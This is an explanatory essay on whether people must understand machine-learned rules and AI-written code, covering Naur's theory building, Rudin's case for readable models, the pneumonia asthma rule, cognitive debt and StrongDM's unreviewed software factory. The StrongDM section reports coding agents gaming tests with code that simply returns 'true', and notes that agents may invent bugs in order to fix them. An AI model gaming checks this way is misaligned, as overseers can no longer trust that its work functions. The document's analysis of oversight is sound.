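# Human understanding and oversight of machine-learned rules and AI-written code

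## What a machine-learned rule is and how it enters software

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer works out a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it. To build a spam filter this way, a training process goes through many messages that people have already labeled "spam" or "not spam" and adjusts a set of numbers until the filter reproduces most of those labels. The result is a learned rule, a mapping from inputs (messages) to outputs ("spam" or "not spam") fitted to data.

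Learned rules enter software in two ways. A company can run a trained model inside its product, as with the spam filter, or have a model write ordinary source code that goes into the product. People can read this code, but increasingly they don't, and engineers disagree about how much that matters. Some think a person must understand code before anyone relies on it. Others think it is enough to test the code's behavior, or would leave the checking to other AI models or to mathematical proof.

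### How training fits a rule to data

An imaginary online shop wants to stop fraudulent orders. Its records of 1,000 past orders show whether each one came in at night (between midnight and 5 a.m.) or by day.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Day | 40 | 760 | 800 |

The shop picks a simple model, score = a + w × night, where "night" is 1 for a night order and 0 for a day order. Fraudulent orders should score close to 1 and honest ones close to 0. The error is the average squared difference between the score and the right answer, which is either 1 or 0.

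Training starts with a and w at zero, so every order scores 0 and the error is 0.2. The training process calculates how a small change in a or w would affect the error, then shifts both in the direction that lowers it. With a step size of 0.1, the first step takes a to 0.04 and w to 0.032, and the error falls to about 0.176. After many steps, the numbers settle at a = 0.05 and w = 0.75, where the error is 0.07 and no further change can reduce it. A day order now scores 0.05 and a night order 0.80, which are the shares of fraud in the two rows of the table. If the shop holds back every order that scores above 0.5, it holds the night orders and classifies 920 of 1,000 orders correctly, compared with 800 if it held none.

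Training captures correlation, whether or not there is a cause behind it. The hour of an order does not make it fraudulent. Most of the fraud might have come from one gang whose members happened to work at night, but this would play no part in training, which uses only the four counts. If the late hour did cause people to commit fraud, and the four counts were the same, training would still produce 0.05 and 0.75.

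As long as the gang and the customers keep ordering at the same times of day, the difference does the shop no harm. But suppose the shop starts selling abroad, and 500 of its next 1,000 orders arrive at night by its own clock. The gang still places 160 orders at night, and daytime fraud stays at 40. The rule now holds orders from 340 honest customers and is right about only 620 orders, while holding nothing would still be right about 800. Testing the rule on other orders from the first year would not have revealed this problem, because it would have been right about roughly 92% of those too.

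### Weights and source code

Practitioners call numbers like a and w the model's weights. The shop can interpret its two weights because somebody labelled the column "night". *Hello Deep Learning*, an online tutorial, uses a larger model, a grid of weights that tells a handwritten 3 from a 7 by multiplying each pixel of the image by a weight. A person can still set the weights by hand at that size, and the tutorial does so before using training instead, but nobody can do this for a large network.

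Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, named this way of programming "Software 2.0" in a 2017 essay of the same title. He used "Software 1.0" for explicit instructions that a programmer writes in a language such as Python or C++. Software 2.0 consists of weights, which he called a "human unfriendly" language. People don't write it directly, because a typical network already had millions of weights and Karpathy had found coding in them "kind of hard" (quoted in Boykis, 2017, *Data ex machina*). They instead specify what they want, for instance with example inputs and outputs, and a computer searches for a program that fits.

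Karpathy also compared training to compiling, an analogy that Willison (2022) reproduced. Programmers ordinarily write source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the file that the machine runs and hardly anyone reads. In Software 2.0 the dataset and the bare design of the network take the place of source code, and training compiles them into the finished network. The analogy fits the work developers do, since they spend their time collecting and cleaning data. It fits less well on understanding, because a compiler translates instructions that somebody wrote and could explain, whereas nobody at the shop wrote, or even thought of, a rule about the night.

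Generated code, meaning source code that an AI model writes, is the other form. The model that writes it is itself a mass of weights, which training fitted to huge quantities of text and code. If the shop asked such a model for a fraud check, it might get back this line:

`if order.hour < 5: hold(order)`

Any programmer can read that line, see that it depends on the hour, and ask why, but nobody can do the same with an unlabelled 0.75 among billions of other numbers. A model made up of such numbers produced the line, and reading the line does not reveal why. A reader has to judge the code on its merits because they cannot ask the author for the real reason.

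The code's readability also depends on the model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its own model, Claude, defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. Many of the company's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and roughly equal to it by mid-2026, though they did not all agree.

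### The path of a change

Early chatbots returned snippets of code that people copied into their own files. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents as tools that inspect files, run commands and create or modify files on a user's behalf. In the paper's data on Codex, OpenAI's agent, more than 10% of users had three or more agents running at once at some point each week.

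Suppose an employee of the shop asks a coding agent to hold back orders that look fraudulent. The request is the only step that almost always involves a person. Someone has decided that fraud is worth stopping and has written a specification, a statement of what the program should do. This one is vague, so the agent has to decide what "looks fraudulent" means.

The agent then reads the shop's existing code, writes a change, runs it and fixes whatever breaks. The employee can follow every command and interrupt, or leave the agent to work unattended. Over the past year, Anthropic staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude mid-task less and less often, even on the most open-ended work.

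The tests come next. These small programs run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A person can write them before the agent starts or read the ones the agent wrote, but many people will do neither. If the agent wrote both the line about the hour and its test, the test may check only that the shop holds an order placed at three in the morning, which it does, so the test passes.

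The agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase that shows the lines it adds and removes. A person can read the whole change at this point, before it merges. The reviewer may also be another model. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer check proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. When the company tested this tool against its own history, it found that reviewing every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Skilled engineers had let those bugs through, so the tool is useful, but people or other tools would still need to find the remaining two thirds.

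Merging makes the change part of the code that everyone shares. Many teams require a named person to approve it first, usually by pressing a button. Release then gives customers the new version. The team can choose the date, start with a small group of users, watch for complaints and withdraw the change. At the shop, employees may not learn until after release that an order from a customer in another time zone never went through.

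### Approval, evaluation and understanding

A manager at the shop approves the change by pressing the merge button, whether or not anyone has read it. Approval means only that the manager has permitted the change.

Human evaluation is a person's judgement of whether the change is right, based on examining the code or its behaviour. The manager could competently evaluate the rule by running it on last year's orders and seeing that it gets 92% of them right, but the rule would still have passed.

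Understanding code takes more than being able to read it. A person who understands code can explain why it does what it does, predict what it will do in new cases and change it safely. A manager who understands the rule knows that it depends on one gang's working hours, and expects trouble when the shop opens abroad. A programmer who has never heard of the gang can follow the line about the hour, but can't explain why it is there.

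Researchers have not settled on a word for checking AI-generated code. Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, list "verify", "double-check", "assess" and "inspect" among the terms in use. In their survey of 163 software professionals in Finland, they used "validation", which they took from an earlier study of programmers and defined as any behaviour meant to raise the user's confidence that the code matches their intent. This broad definition covers reading the code, running it, looking up documentation and recognising a familiar pattern at a glance, and a programmer can become confident in any of these ways and still be wrong.

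Määttä and colleagues also distinguish direct evaluation, which takes time and effort to understand the code, from indirect evaluation, such as asking an AI model to criticise or test it. Earlier research found that developers tend to avoid the effort of understanding code when their priority is to finish the task. Deadlines therefore push people toward indirect evaluation, which can easily lead to approving code without evaluating it. Some engineers use the term "comprehension debt" for the gap between the code a team runs and the code that anyone on the team understands.

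Company statements seldom make clear which of these happened. Futurism's *This helps our engineers do more and move faster* quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying in October 2024 that engineers "reviewed and accepted" the company's AI-generated code. By April 2026 the phrase was "approved by engineers" (Kanchwala, 2026, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*). The change of verb may mean nothing, but an engineer can approve code without reading it, and nobody outside Google can tell from the newer wording how often that happens.

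### Shapiro's levels

In January 2026, Dan Shapiro's *The Five Levels* proposed a scale for how much coding work people hand over to AI. Shapiro reported watching dozens of companies struggle to use AI for coding, each moving through the same levels. The scale has six levels, numbered zero to five. The table follows the summaries in Willison's post, also titled *The Five Levels* (2026), and Phoenix's *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*.

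| Level | Shapiro's image | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Approves every character before it reaches the disk |
| 1 | Coding intern | Hands over small, unimportant pieces and reviews them in full |
| 2 | Junior developer | Works alongside the model and still reviews every line |
| 3 | Developer | Stops writing code and reviews it full time |
| 4 | Engineering team | Writes specifications and plans, leaves for hours, checks whether the tests pass |
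| 5 | Dark software factory | Supplies specifications and reads no code |

The image at level 5 comes from a robot factory run by the Japanese company Fanuc, which can stay dark because robots don't need light. A few very small teams already work at this level, including one at the security company StrongDM.

The most important break here is between levels 3 and 4, where people stop evaluating code and evaluate only its behaviour. Shapiro took the scale from the levels of driving automation used by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, and the comparison can mislead on this point. In NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a person at level 3 only has to be available to take over when the car signals, whereas at Shapiro's level 3 someone reads code changes all day. Phoenix adds that the level a team can reach depends on its repository (the store that holds its code), not on the developer or the model.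 On that view, a better model will not by itself move a team from level 3 to level 4, because the team needs checks good enough to replace reading the code.

### How much code AI writes

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that the company merged to production in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders had been giving a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier said that AI was writing 90% of the code on many of its teams, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the average for merged lines across the whole company closer to 50%.

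The newest figure, from Anthropic's stock-market listing documents, is that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out that the prospectus does not define a contribution or give the share of generated code that reaches production without human edits.

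AI wrote 75% of new code at Google in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the rate in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models. People at the company still set research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system, as OpenAI had written in September.

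These companies are not typical. Professionals surveyed by the software firm Sonar estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that nobody has measured the share across the industry. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* collects figures from about a dozen companies and warns that some refer to new code, others to shipped code or to work that AI only assisted.

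Volume may matter more than share for human understanding. Anthropic put the typical engineer's merged code in the second quarter of 2026 at eight times the 2024 level, but warned that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity. The listing documents give an average of more than 45 times for the third quarter. The two figures may not describe the same growth, because a few people running many agents could raise the average far above the typical figure. An engineer who used to merge 100 lines a day would now be responsible for 800 at eight times the volume, or 4,500 at 45 times. Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck.

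In a later filing, covered in Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), the company said it does not expect to be able to safely let Claude build successive generations of its most advanced models with full autonomy and without meaningful human supervision or understanding. Read literally, this wording implies that supervision by people who do not understand the code would be enough.

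## The case that people must understand the code

The argument that people must understand code is much older than AI-written code. Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that programmers' main product is their own understanding of how a program deals with some part of the world, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, people have a theory of something if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

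### A program as its makers' theory

Naur's main evidence came from a compiler. A team he called group A had written it, and it worked very well. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language and run it on another computer. Group A gave group B the annotated code and extensive written discussion of the design, and agreed to advise them.

Group B sent its plans for the extensions to group A for review. In several major cases, group B had not used facilities already built into the compiler, although the documentation discussed them at length. Instead, it had proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. Group A's members saw this at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but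 the many additions around it had made it useless.

Group B was motivated and had the documents, but in Naur's view it lacked group A's theory of the program. He argued that programmers who have the theory can say which part of the world each part of the program corresponds to, justify why each part is the way it is, and work out how best to change the program. To change it well, they have to see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thought nobody could reduce that kind of resemblance to rules, just as nobody can write down the criteria by which they recognise a face.

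Programmers can usually make a change in several ways that all produce the right behaviour. Some fit the theory, while others are patches that make the next change harder. Both kinds will pass tests of behaviour, and on Naur's account only someone who has the theory can tell them apart.

Naur also called a program alive while a team that has its theory controls it, and dead once that team breaks up. A dead program can still run and produce useful results, and people notice its death only when they want a change that nobody can make intelligently. Naur considered it "strictly impossible" to rebuild a theory from documentation alone, and advised new teams to throw the old code away and solve the problem afresh.

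The compiler story shows only that good documents gave one team too little guidance on some important decisions. The team still finished the compiler it wanted, with advice. Naur's other case was a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. The people who diagnosed its faults relied on years of experience and the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. Neither case shows that no document could ever be enough. Naur based that claim on the argument about resemblance, and his example of faces is less convincing now that trained models can recognise them, although still not by criteria that anyone can read.

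### Rules that nobody can read

Nobody can explain a large trained model the way Group A could explain its compiler. David Parnas, who had been programming for six decades, thought this made such models unfit for serious work. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Communications of the ACM, 2017), he asked for software that its makers can show to behave correctly in any situation that might arise. He also wanted them to document the conditions it is meant for and have it warn users who go outside those conditions.

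Parnas classed machine learning as heuristic, meaning that it depends on rules of thumb drawn from experience without a theory to support them. People can use rules of thumb safely because most people will refuse to do something stupid, whereas a computer will follow the rule anyway. He recalled a box that a fellow student, Robert Dupchak, built around 1964 to play a guessing game with pennies. The box only recorded its opponent's past moves and played as if the patterns would repeat. It beat everyone, so they assumed it was very intelligent, but anyone who knew how it worked could beat it. The online shop's rule about night orders has the same weakness, since a gang that found out about it would order at noon instead.

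"We cannot trust a device unless we know how it works," Parnas concluded, though he made an exception for uses where a wrong answer does little harm. He wrote that neural networks could perform simple tasks and that conventional programs were generally more efficient, but this is no longer true of translation or writing code. His main complaint, that nobody knows when a network will fail, can still apply to a model that performs well on average.

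Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made a narrower demand in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She proposed that for certain decisions in areas such as bail, parole and medical treatment, nobody should deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. She called a model a black box if it was secret or too complicated for people to follow. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a stricter version, in which whoever deploys the black box has to prove that no readable model comes close to its accuracy.

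Rudin argued that readable models are often no worse than unreadable ones. US courts use a secret scoring system called COMPAS, with more than 130 factors, to predict whether people will be arrested again. Rudin compared it with three rules that a learning algorithm had found in data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The rules and COMPAS had similar error rates. A long form also gives staff more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. However, COMPAS is an imperfect example of a learned rule, since experts designed it and it is a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret.

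Rudin also rejected the usual compromise, which is to keep the black box and build a second model to explain it. If the second model agrees with the first 90% of the time, it is wrong about the first in one case in ten. Even where the two agree, they may base their predictions on different information. Suppose a black box uses only age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the data. An explanatory model could reproduce most of its predictions from race, and a defendant would hear that the computer predicted an arrest "because they are black", even though the black box did not use race.

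Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. Her proposal offers no substitute for a coding model, because no short list of rules can write software. It applies better to the code such a model writes, because a team can require that code to be readable by people.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) contains the best-known example of what reading a learned rule can reveal. The example comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home.

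Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one set of patients they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each patient feature a single weight. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

The researchers also tried a less accurate method that produces readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the patients in the data, because hospitals usually put people with asthma straight into intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide on admissions would have sent them home, and without hospital care their risk would have been much higher.

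Testing could not reveal the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of asthma patients died under intensive care and 20% would have died at home. A model that learns from the hospitals' records will put their risk at 5%. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs the 20% figure, but it isn't in the records because hospitals hardly ever sent these patients home.

Holding back some of the records for testing does not catch this error. The dataset that Caruana and colleagues used had 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing. The test patients had received the same kind of care, so about 5% of those with asthma would have died, as in the training data, and the model would have passed. A model that correctly gave the risk of death at home as 20% would have done worse on the test.

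The team knew how to fix the asthma problem in the neural network, for example by removing asthma from the data and retraining. They dropped the network anyway because they could not tell what else was wrong with it. Pregnant women, for instance, may also have received prompt care, and the network may have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team chose logistic regression for use on patients. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

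Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the old data. The model adds up a separate risk score for each of 46 features, such as age or heart rate, and for ten pairs of features. People can see every score on a graph. The model scored 0.8576 on the test patients, slightly better than logistic regression (0.8432) and random forests (0.8460), a method whose results are hard to read. It too gave asthma patients a lower risk, and did the same for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Doctors could delete any of these scores or redraw the graph.

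The team had therefore probably been right to worry. In a later talk, summarized in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said he believed the old neural network had learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had known at the time, because the method that found the asthma rule had missed them. If the team had fixed only the asthma rule, the network might have sent heart patients home.

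To spot the problem, a person reading the rule also had to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. With chest pain, Caruana and colleagues could only suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explained the lower predicted risk. A tester could also have found the asthma rule without reading it, by entering the same patient into the neural network twice, with and without asthma, and seeing the risk fall. Doing this for 46 features is easy enough, but there are also 1,035 pairs of features, and a person with medical knowledge would still have to say which results made sense.

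Whether the asthma rule is a mistake depends on what the model is for. Caruana's 2022 slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describe the unrepaired model as a good one for health insurers, who need to predict deaths under the care that patients actually get. The same model needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose a treatment. Nobody could learn this from the model alone, however readable it was. They would also need to know how the program relates to the world, which Naur thought its makers carried in their heads.

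### Debts of understanding

People can read generated code, unlike neural networks, but they don't get the experience of writing it. Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher at the University of Victoria in Canada, built on Naur to explain why this matters. In *Cognitive Debt*, Storey (2026) described a team of students who were developing a product quickly and, by week seven or eight, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

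Programmers have long used "technical debt" for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Storey uses "cognitive debt" for the loss of a team's shared understanding. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), she added "intent debt", the lack of any written record of a system's goals, constraints and reasons. Developers have to form some idea of how code works to write it themselves, even badly, but they can accept generated code without doing so. AI may reduce technical debt by tidying the code while cognitive and intent debt grow.

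Simon Willison, an experienced programmer, reported in *How Generative and Agentic AI Shift Concern from Technical Debt* (2026) that he had asked AI for entire features without reviewing the code. This worked surprisingly well, but he got lost in his own projects and eventually could not decide with confidence what to do next.

In *Comprehension Debt* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani focused more on code review. He argued that comprehension debt, meaning code that nobody understands, builds up because reviewers can no longer keep pace. Senior engineers could once review code faster than junior engineers could write it, but junior engineers can now generate it faster than senior engineers can check it. The code also looks tidy, which reviewers have learned to take as a good sign. Tests help, but people don't write tests for problems that haven't occurred to them. Osmani's example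 of such a problem is an item that turns completely transparent when a user drags it.

*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) went further and argued that programmers need to understand a system better when they use AI than when they don't. Someone working on unfamiliar code without AI can't make progress until they understand it. A reviewer can approve a finished change that has passed its tests without understanding it, and see no immediate sign of a problem. Reviewers therefore have to judge how well they understand the code, and people are poor at such judgements. Spinellis cited research in which students overestimated how well they could explain everyday devices such as can openers and sewing machines. He thought the same could well apply to code, though the research did not test this.

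This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Storey drew on one team of students, and Willison on his own projects. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that studies of how well people understand particular pieces of software are still rare, though experiments on developers' comprehension have begun.

Acting on the argument would also slow teams down. In her first post, Storey suggested that teams might require at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships. At Anthropic, where the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code in mid-2026 as in 2024, such a rule would eliminate much of the extra speed. Storey argues that teams can't stay fast without understanding their code.

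### Three replies

Many engineers reply that nobody understood large systems before AI either. Tanglao (2026), in *since the world wide phone system nobody knows how the whole system*, quotes a post by Lorin Hochstein, who writes the blog Surfing Complexity. Telephone networks have so many layers, built in so many places, that no one person can understand the whole. Many developers are also fundamentally wrong about how the processors they program work. Hochstein expects AI to make matters worse, but points out that people have long lived with partial knowledge.

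The position can easily accommodate this. Naur thought of a program's theory as something a team holds, and Storey says that no single person needs to understand everything. It is enough if somebody understands each part and the team's knowledge overlaps enough for its members to work together. A telephone network can meet that condition, but generated code that nobody has read cannot. Old software whose programmers have left is harder for the position to explain, because companies still use it. Naur would have called it dead, and his followers have to say that dead software is tolerable as long as nobody needs to change it much.

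A second reply is that people need to understand only some layers of a system. Programmers rely on compilers and operating systems they have never read, so perhaps they could rely on generated code in the same way and understand only the specification. The view that people must understand the code is compatible with part of this reply. Storey (2026), in *Cognitive Debt Revisited*, accepts that a system's theory is spread across people, documents, tests and, increasingly, AI agents. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) measures cognitive debt against the understanding that a team's current or future work requires, so a throwaway prototype might create hardly any.

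But programmers can safely ignore a compiler because other people understand it and the definition of the programming language fixes what each line means. A request to a coding agent leaves much more open. Osmani observes that two engineers working from the same specification will produce programs that behave differently in many ways, some of which will matter to users. When the shop asked for orders that looked fraudulent to be held, for example, it did not mention time zones. A specification that settled every such question would be nearly as long and detailed as the program. How much code people can safely leave unread therefore depends on how tightly specifications and tests can constrain its behavior.

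The third reply, that AI can explain code whenever somebody asks, is the hardest for defenders of the position to answer. Rudin's objection to explanations is weaker here, because a reader can compare an explanation with the code, which they can't do with a black box. But the reader has to make that comparison, and Storey warns that teams may let AI write the documentation and mistake having it for understanding the system. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a tool meant to avoid this, which leads people through a codebase step by step. AI suggests stops and looks for outdated ones, while people choose what matters, check it and write the explanation. Defenders of the position can accept AI that helps a person understand the code in this way.

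This argument is weaker against the idea that the understanding need not be in a person. Burke (2026) explains in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* that Naur's view leaves the theory with the programmer because a model does not learn during a session, and its only memory of earlier work is text fed back into it. Burke also describes a rival view from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who believed that good prose written alongside the code could convey a program's theory. If Knuth was right, an agent could get the theory by reading that prose.

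Monperrus (2026) argues in *Knowledge as Code* that code can both hold knowledge and check it without a human reader. In a simplified example, code calculates the dose of radiation that a hospital machine delivers at a given depth in the body. The code contains a figure from a physics table for how quickly radiation weakens with depth, and another for the machine's output, measured at 10 cm. A test repeats the measurement and fails if the calculated dose is off by 2% or more, so it will catch drift in the machine's output.

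The same test would miss a mistake in the figure from the physics table. The code uses that figure both to work out the machine's output at 10 cm and to calculate the dose at 10 cm, so any error cancels out. If somebody had typed in double the correct value, the calculated dose at 5 cm would be about 28% too high and the test would still pass. A second measurement at another depth would expose the mistake, but someone has to understand the calculation well enough to see the need for it.

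That someone might be an AI model. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that simple formulas can estimate properties of a program from the internal numbers of the agent editing it, including properties of code the agent has not yet written. This does not show that an agent can explain a design or keep it sound for years. The decay of group B's compiler was discovered after about ten years, and coding agents have not existed that long. Still, Naur's belief that a theory is "inextricably bound to human beings" now needs evidence. A present-day model with medical knowledge might well have flagged the asthma rule as doubtful. People who accept this can still insist that a person should understand what a program is for and whose interests it affects, but that requires much less than understanding the code.

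## The case that tested behaviour is enough

A team can know that a program works without knowing why. On this view, a long enough record of correct behaviour justifies relying on the program, and careful testing is a better reason to trust it than a reviewer's opinion of the code. Understanding may still help people build and repair software, but they don't need it to trust the program.

### Medicines and simulations

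The best-known precedent is medicine, where clinical trials can show that a treatment helps without showing how. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have given patients lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, although nobody is sure why it works.

A convincing explanation can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed the theory was false. London concluded that where people know little about underlying causes, the accuracy of a medical AI system matters more than whether anyone can follow its reasoning. He called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something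 that makes up for the lost accuracy. Rudin would reply that simpler models are often just as accurate.

Like Caruana, London thought the asthma rule was a mistake only for some uses. He proposed allowing each system only for the decisions it had been tested on, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. The system would have to do well on data from several places and in a trial against current practice, and hospitals would keep checking it afterwards. Such a trial could have exposed the asthma problem, though it might have harmed some of the patients in it.

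London's argument is weaker for generated code, because it depends on how little anyone knows about the human body. He contrasted medicine with structural engineering, where people understand the relevant causes and can justify the design of a bridge. Generated code is more like the bridge, since a skilled reader with enough time can work out what it does. Code also changes more often than a drug does. Old evidence about aspirin still applies because the chemical is the same, but a coding agent may rewrite a program several times in a day, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

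*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that nobody can explain. A doctor can overrule a prediction that looks wrong, whereas software usually acts before anyone can intervene.

In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek gave the argument a more general form, which they called computational reliabilism. They were writing about computer simulations, which can involve more steps than any person could follow. They started from reliabilism, a theory of knowledge associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, someone who reads a thermometer can know that it is 20 °C outside without knowing why mercury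 expands.

Durán and Formanek thought scientists could trust a simulation on similar grounds, and they described four sources of evidence that it is reliable. Scientists can check that the program solves its equations correctly and agrees with measurements, and they can vary its assumptions to see whether the results hold up. They can also look at how well such simulations have done in the past and draw on expert judgement. A program that an agent has just written has no track record, so its users must rely more on the other three.

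A record of reliability is always a record of doing something in particular. The shop's rule about night orders, for example, was reliable only until customers abroad started buying. A process belongs to many types at once, some more reliable than others, and someone has to decide which type the record is about. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

Programmers make a similar argument about compilers, whose output they hardly ever read. Keles, Menon and colleagues, who describe work at the monitoring company Datadog in *Closing the verification loop*, recall that early programmers resisted compilers because they believed, often correctly, that they could write better low-level code by hand. Later programmers stopped checking the output because compiled programs kept working. If coding agents build up a similar record, reading their code may come to seem just as unnecessary.

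### StrongDM's software factory

The security company StrongDM built a system on this principle. Its software controls which employees can use which services, so a bug could let the wrong person in. In July 2025 its co-founder Justin McCarthy formed an AI team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. The team's rules, published in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), are that people must not write code or review it. McCarthy thought a new version of Claude had made this possible in late 2024. Before that, agents that worked for a long time piled up mistakes until the program collapsed.

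Each job starts with a specification. StrongDM's *The Principles* allows one as short as a few sentences, or a screenshot, but the specifications for the team's own coding agent, Attractor, total almost 5,700 lines.

The team first relied on ordinary tests, but the agents soon gamed some of them with code that simply returned "true". McCarthy responded with held-out scenarios, each describing something a user wants to do from start to finish. The team often stores these outside the codebase, where the agents cannot rewrite them. One scenario might describe a new employee who asks for the finance team's spreadsheets and gets them, but still can't open the payroll. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, compared using these scenarios to hiring an outside team of testers, which works well but is expensive when the testers are people.

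A language model judges whether each run of a scenario would probably have satisfied the user. StrongDM calls the share of runs that pass "satisfaction". If the judge accepted 970 runs out of 1,000, satisfaction would be 97%. McCarthy does not give a minimum score for releasing a program, and Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that no industry standard sets one either.

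StrongDM's software works with outside services such as Slack for messages and Okta for logins. Testing against the real services at full speed would be expensive and might trigger their defences against abuse, so the team had agents build copies of six of them. As Willison understood it, the agents worked from each service's public documentation. Taylor added that the copies also had to work with the most popular software for connecting to the real service. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team compares each copy with the original until it stops finding differences. It can then run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures too dangerous to cause on a live service.

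The agents also need a way to decide when they are done. StrongDM's *Attractor* presents the coding agent as a set of steps, such as implementing a feature or checking its behaviour, with links between them. Some links carry a condition in plain English, and a language model decides whether the work meets it. The agent repeats the steps until the held-out scenarios pass and keep passing.

Chauhan gave practical advice in a later post, navan.dev's *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026). An agent should be able to finish with a completed change, a report that no change is needed, a question for a person, or a technical fault that calls for another try. An agent that has to produce a change may invent a bug and then fix it. For a real bug, Chauhan wants evidence that it occurred before the change and not after. When a run goes wrong, people should repair the part of the factory that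 allowed the mistake, for instance by strengthening a weak scenario, and leave the code to the agents.

### Results so far

The factory produces software that runs. When Willison visited in October 2025, three months after the team started, the team had working demonstrations of the coding agent, the copied services and a crowd of simulated users. It later published a program of about 32,000 lines that stores agents' conversation histories. McCarthy suggested spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI models, and Willison thought this cost would make the method much less interesting.

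The software's quality remains unclear. McCarthy's account gives no defect rate or satisfaction scores, and does not compare the factory with a team that reads its code. AI Engineer's history of software factories describes the factory as one way of dividing the work of checking, not as proof of a general improvement in quality.

The team has also broken up. Commoncog's *Reflections on the Software Dark Factory Q&A* (2026) reported in June that Taylor and Chauhan had left to help other companies build factories, and Sched, a conference website, lists McCarthy as head of a new company. Naur would say the programs they left behind are dead. A good test of his view would be how well other people and agents can maintain those programs.

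StrongDM's new owner, Delinea, has meanwhile put a person back at the end of the process. With Yubico, a maker of physical security keys, it announced a system in which someone must use such a key to authorise high-risk steps, including the release of factory-made software (Delinea and Yubico, 2026). The person who approves a release need not have read any of the code.

Dex Horthy, co-founder of the software company HumanLayer, ran another factory for about four months without anyone looking at the code. Osmani (2026) reported in *Software Factories, Light and Dark* that Horthy considered it a major failure, and that finding the cause took painstaking debugging by hand. Horthy still lets an agent work alone on a small nightly job, which fixes one kind of untidy code and submits a pull request short enough to read. Osmani would leave an agent unattended only where a check is easy to run, frequent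 and hard to fake.

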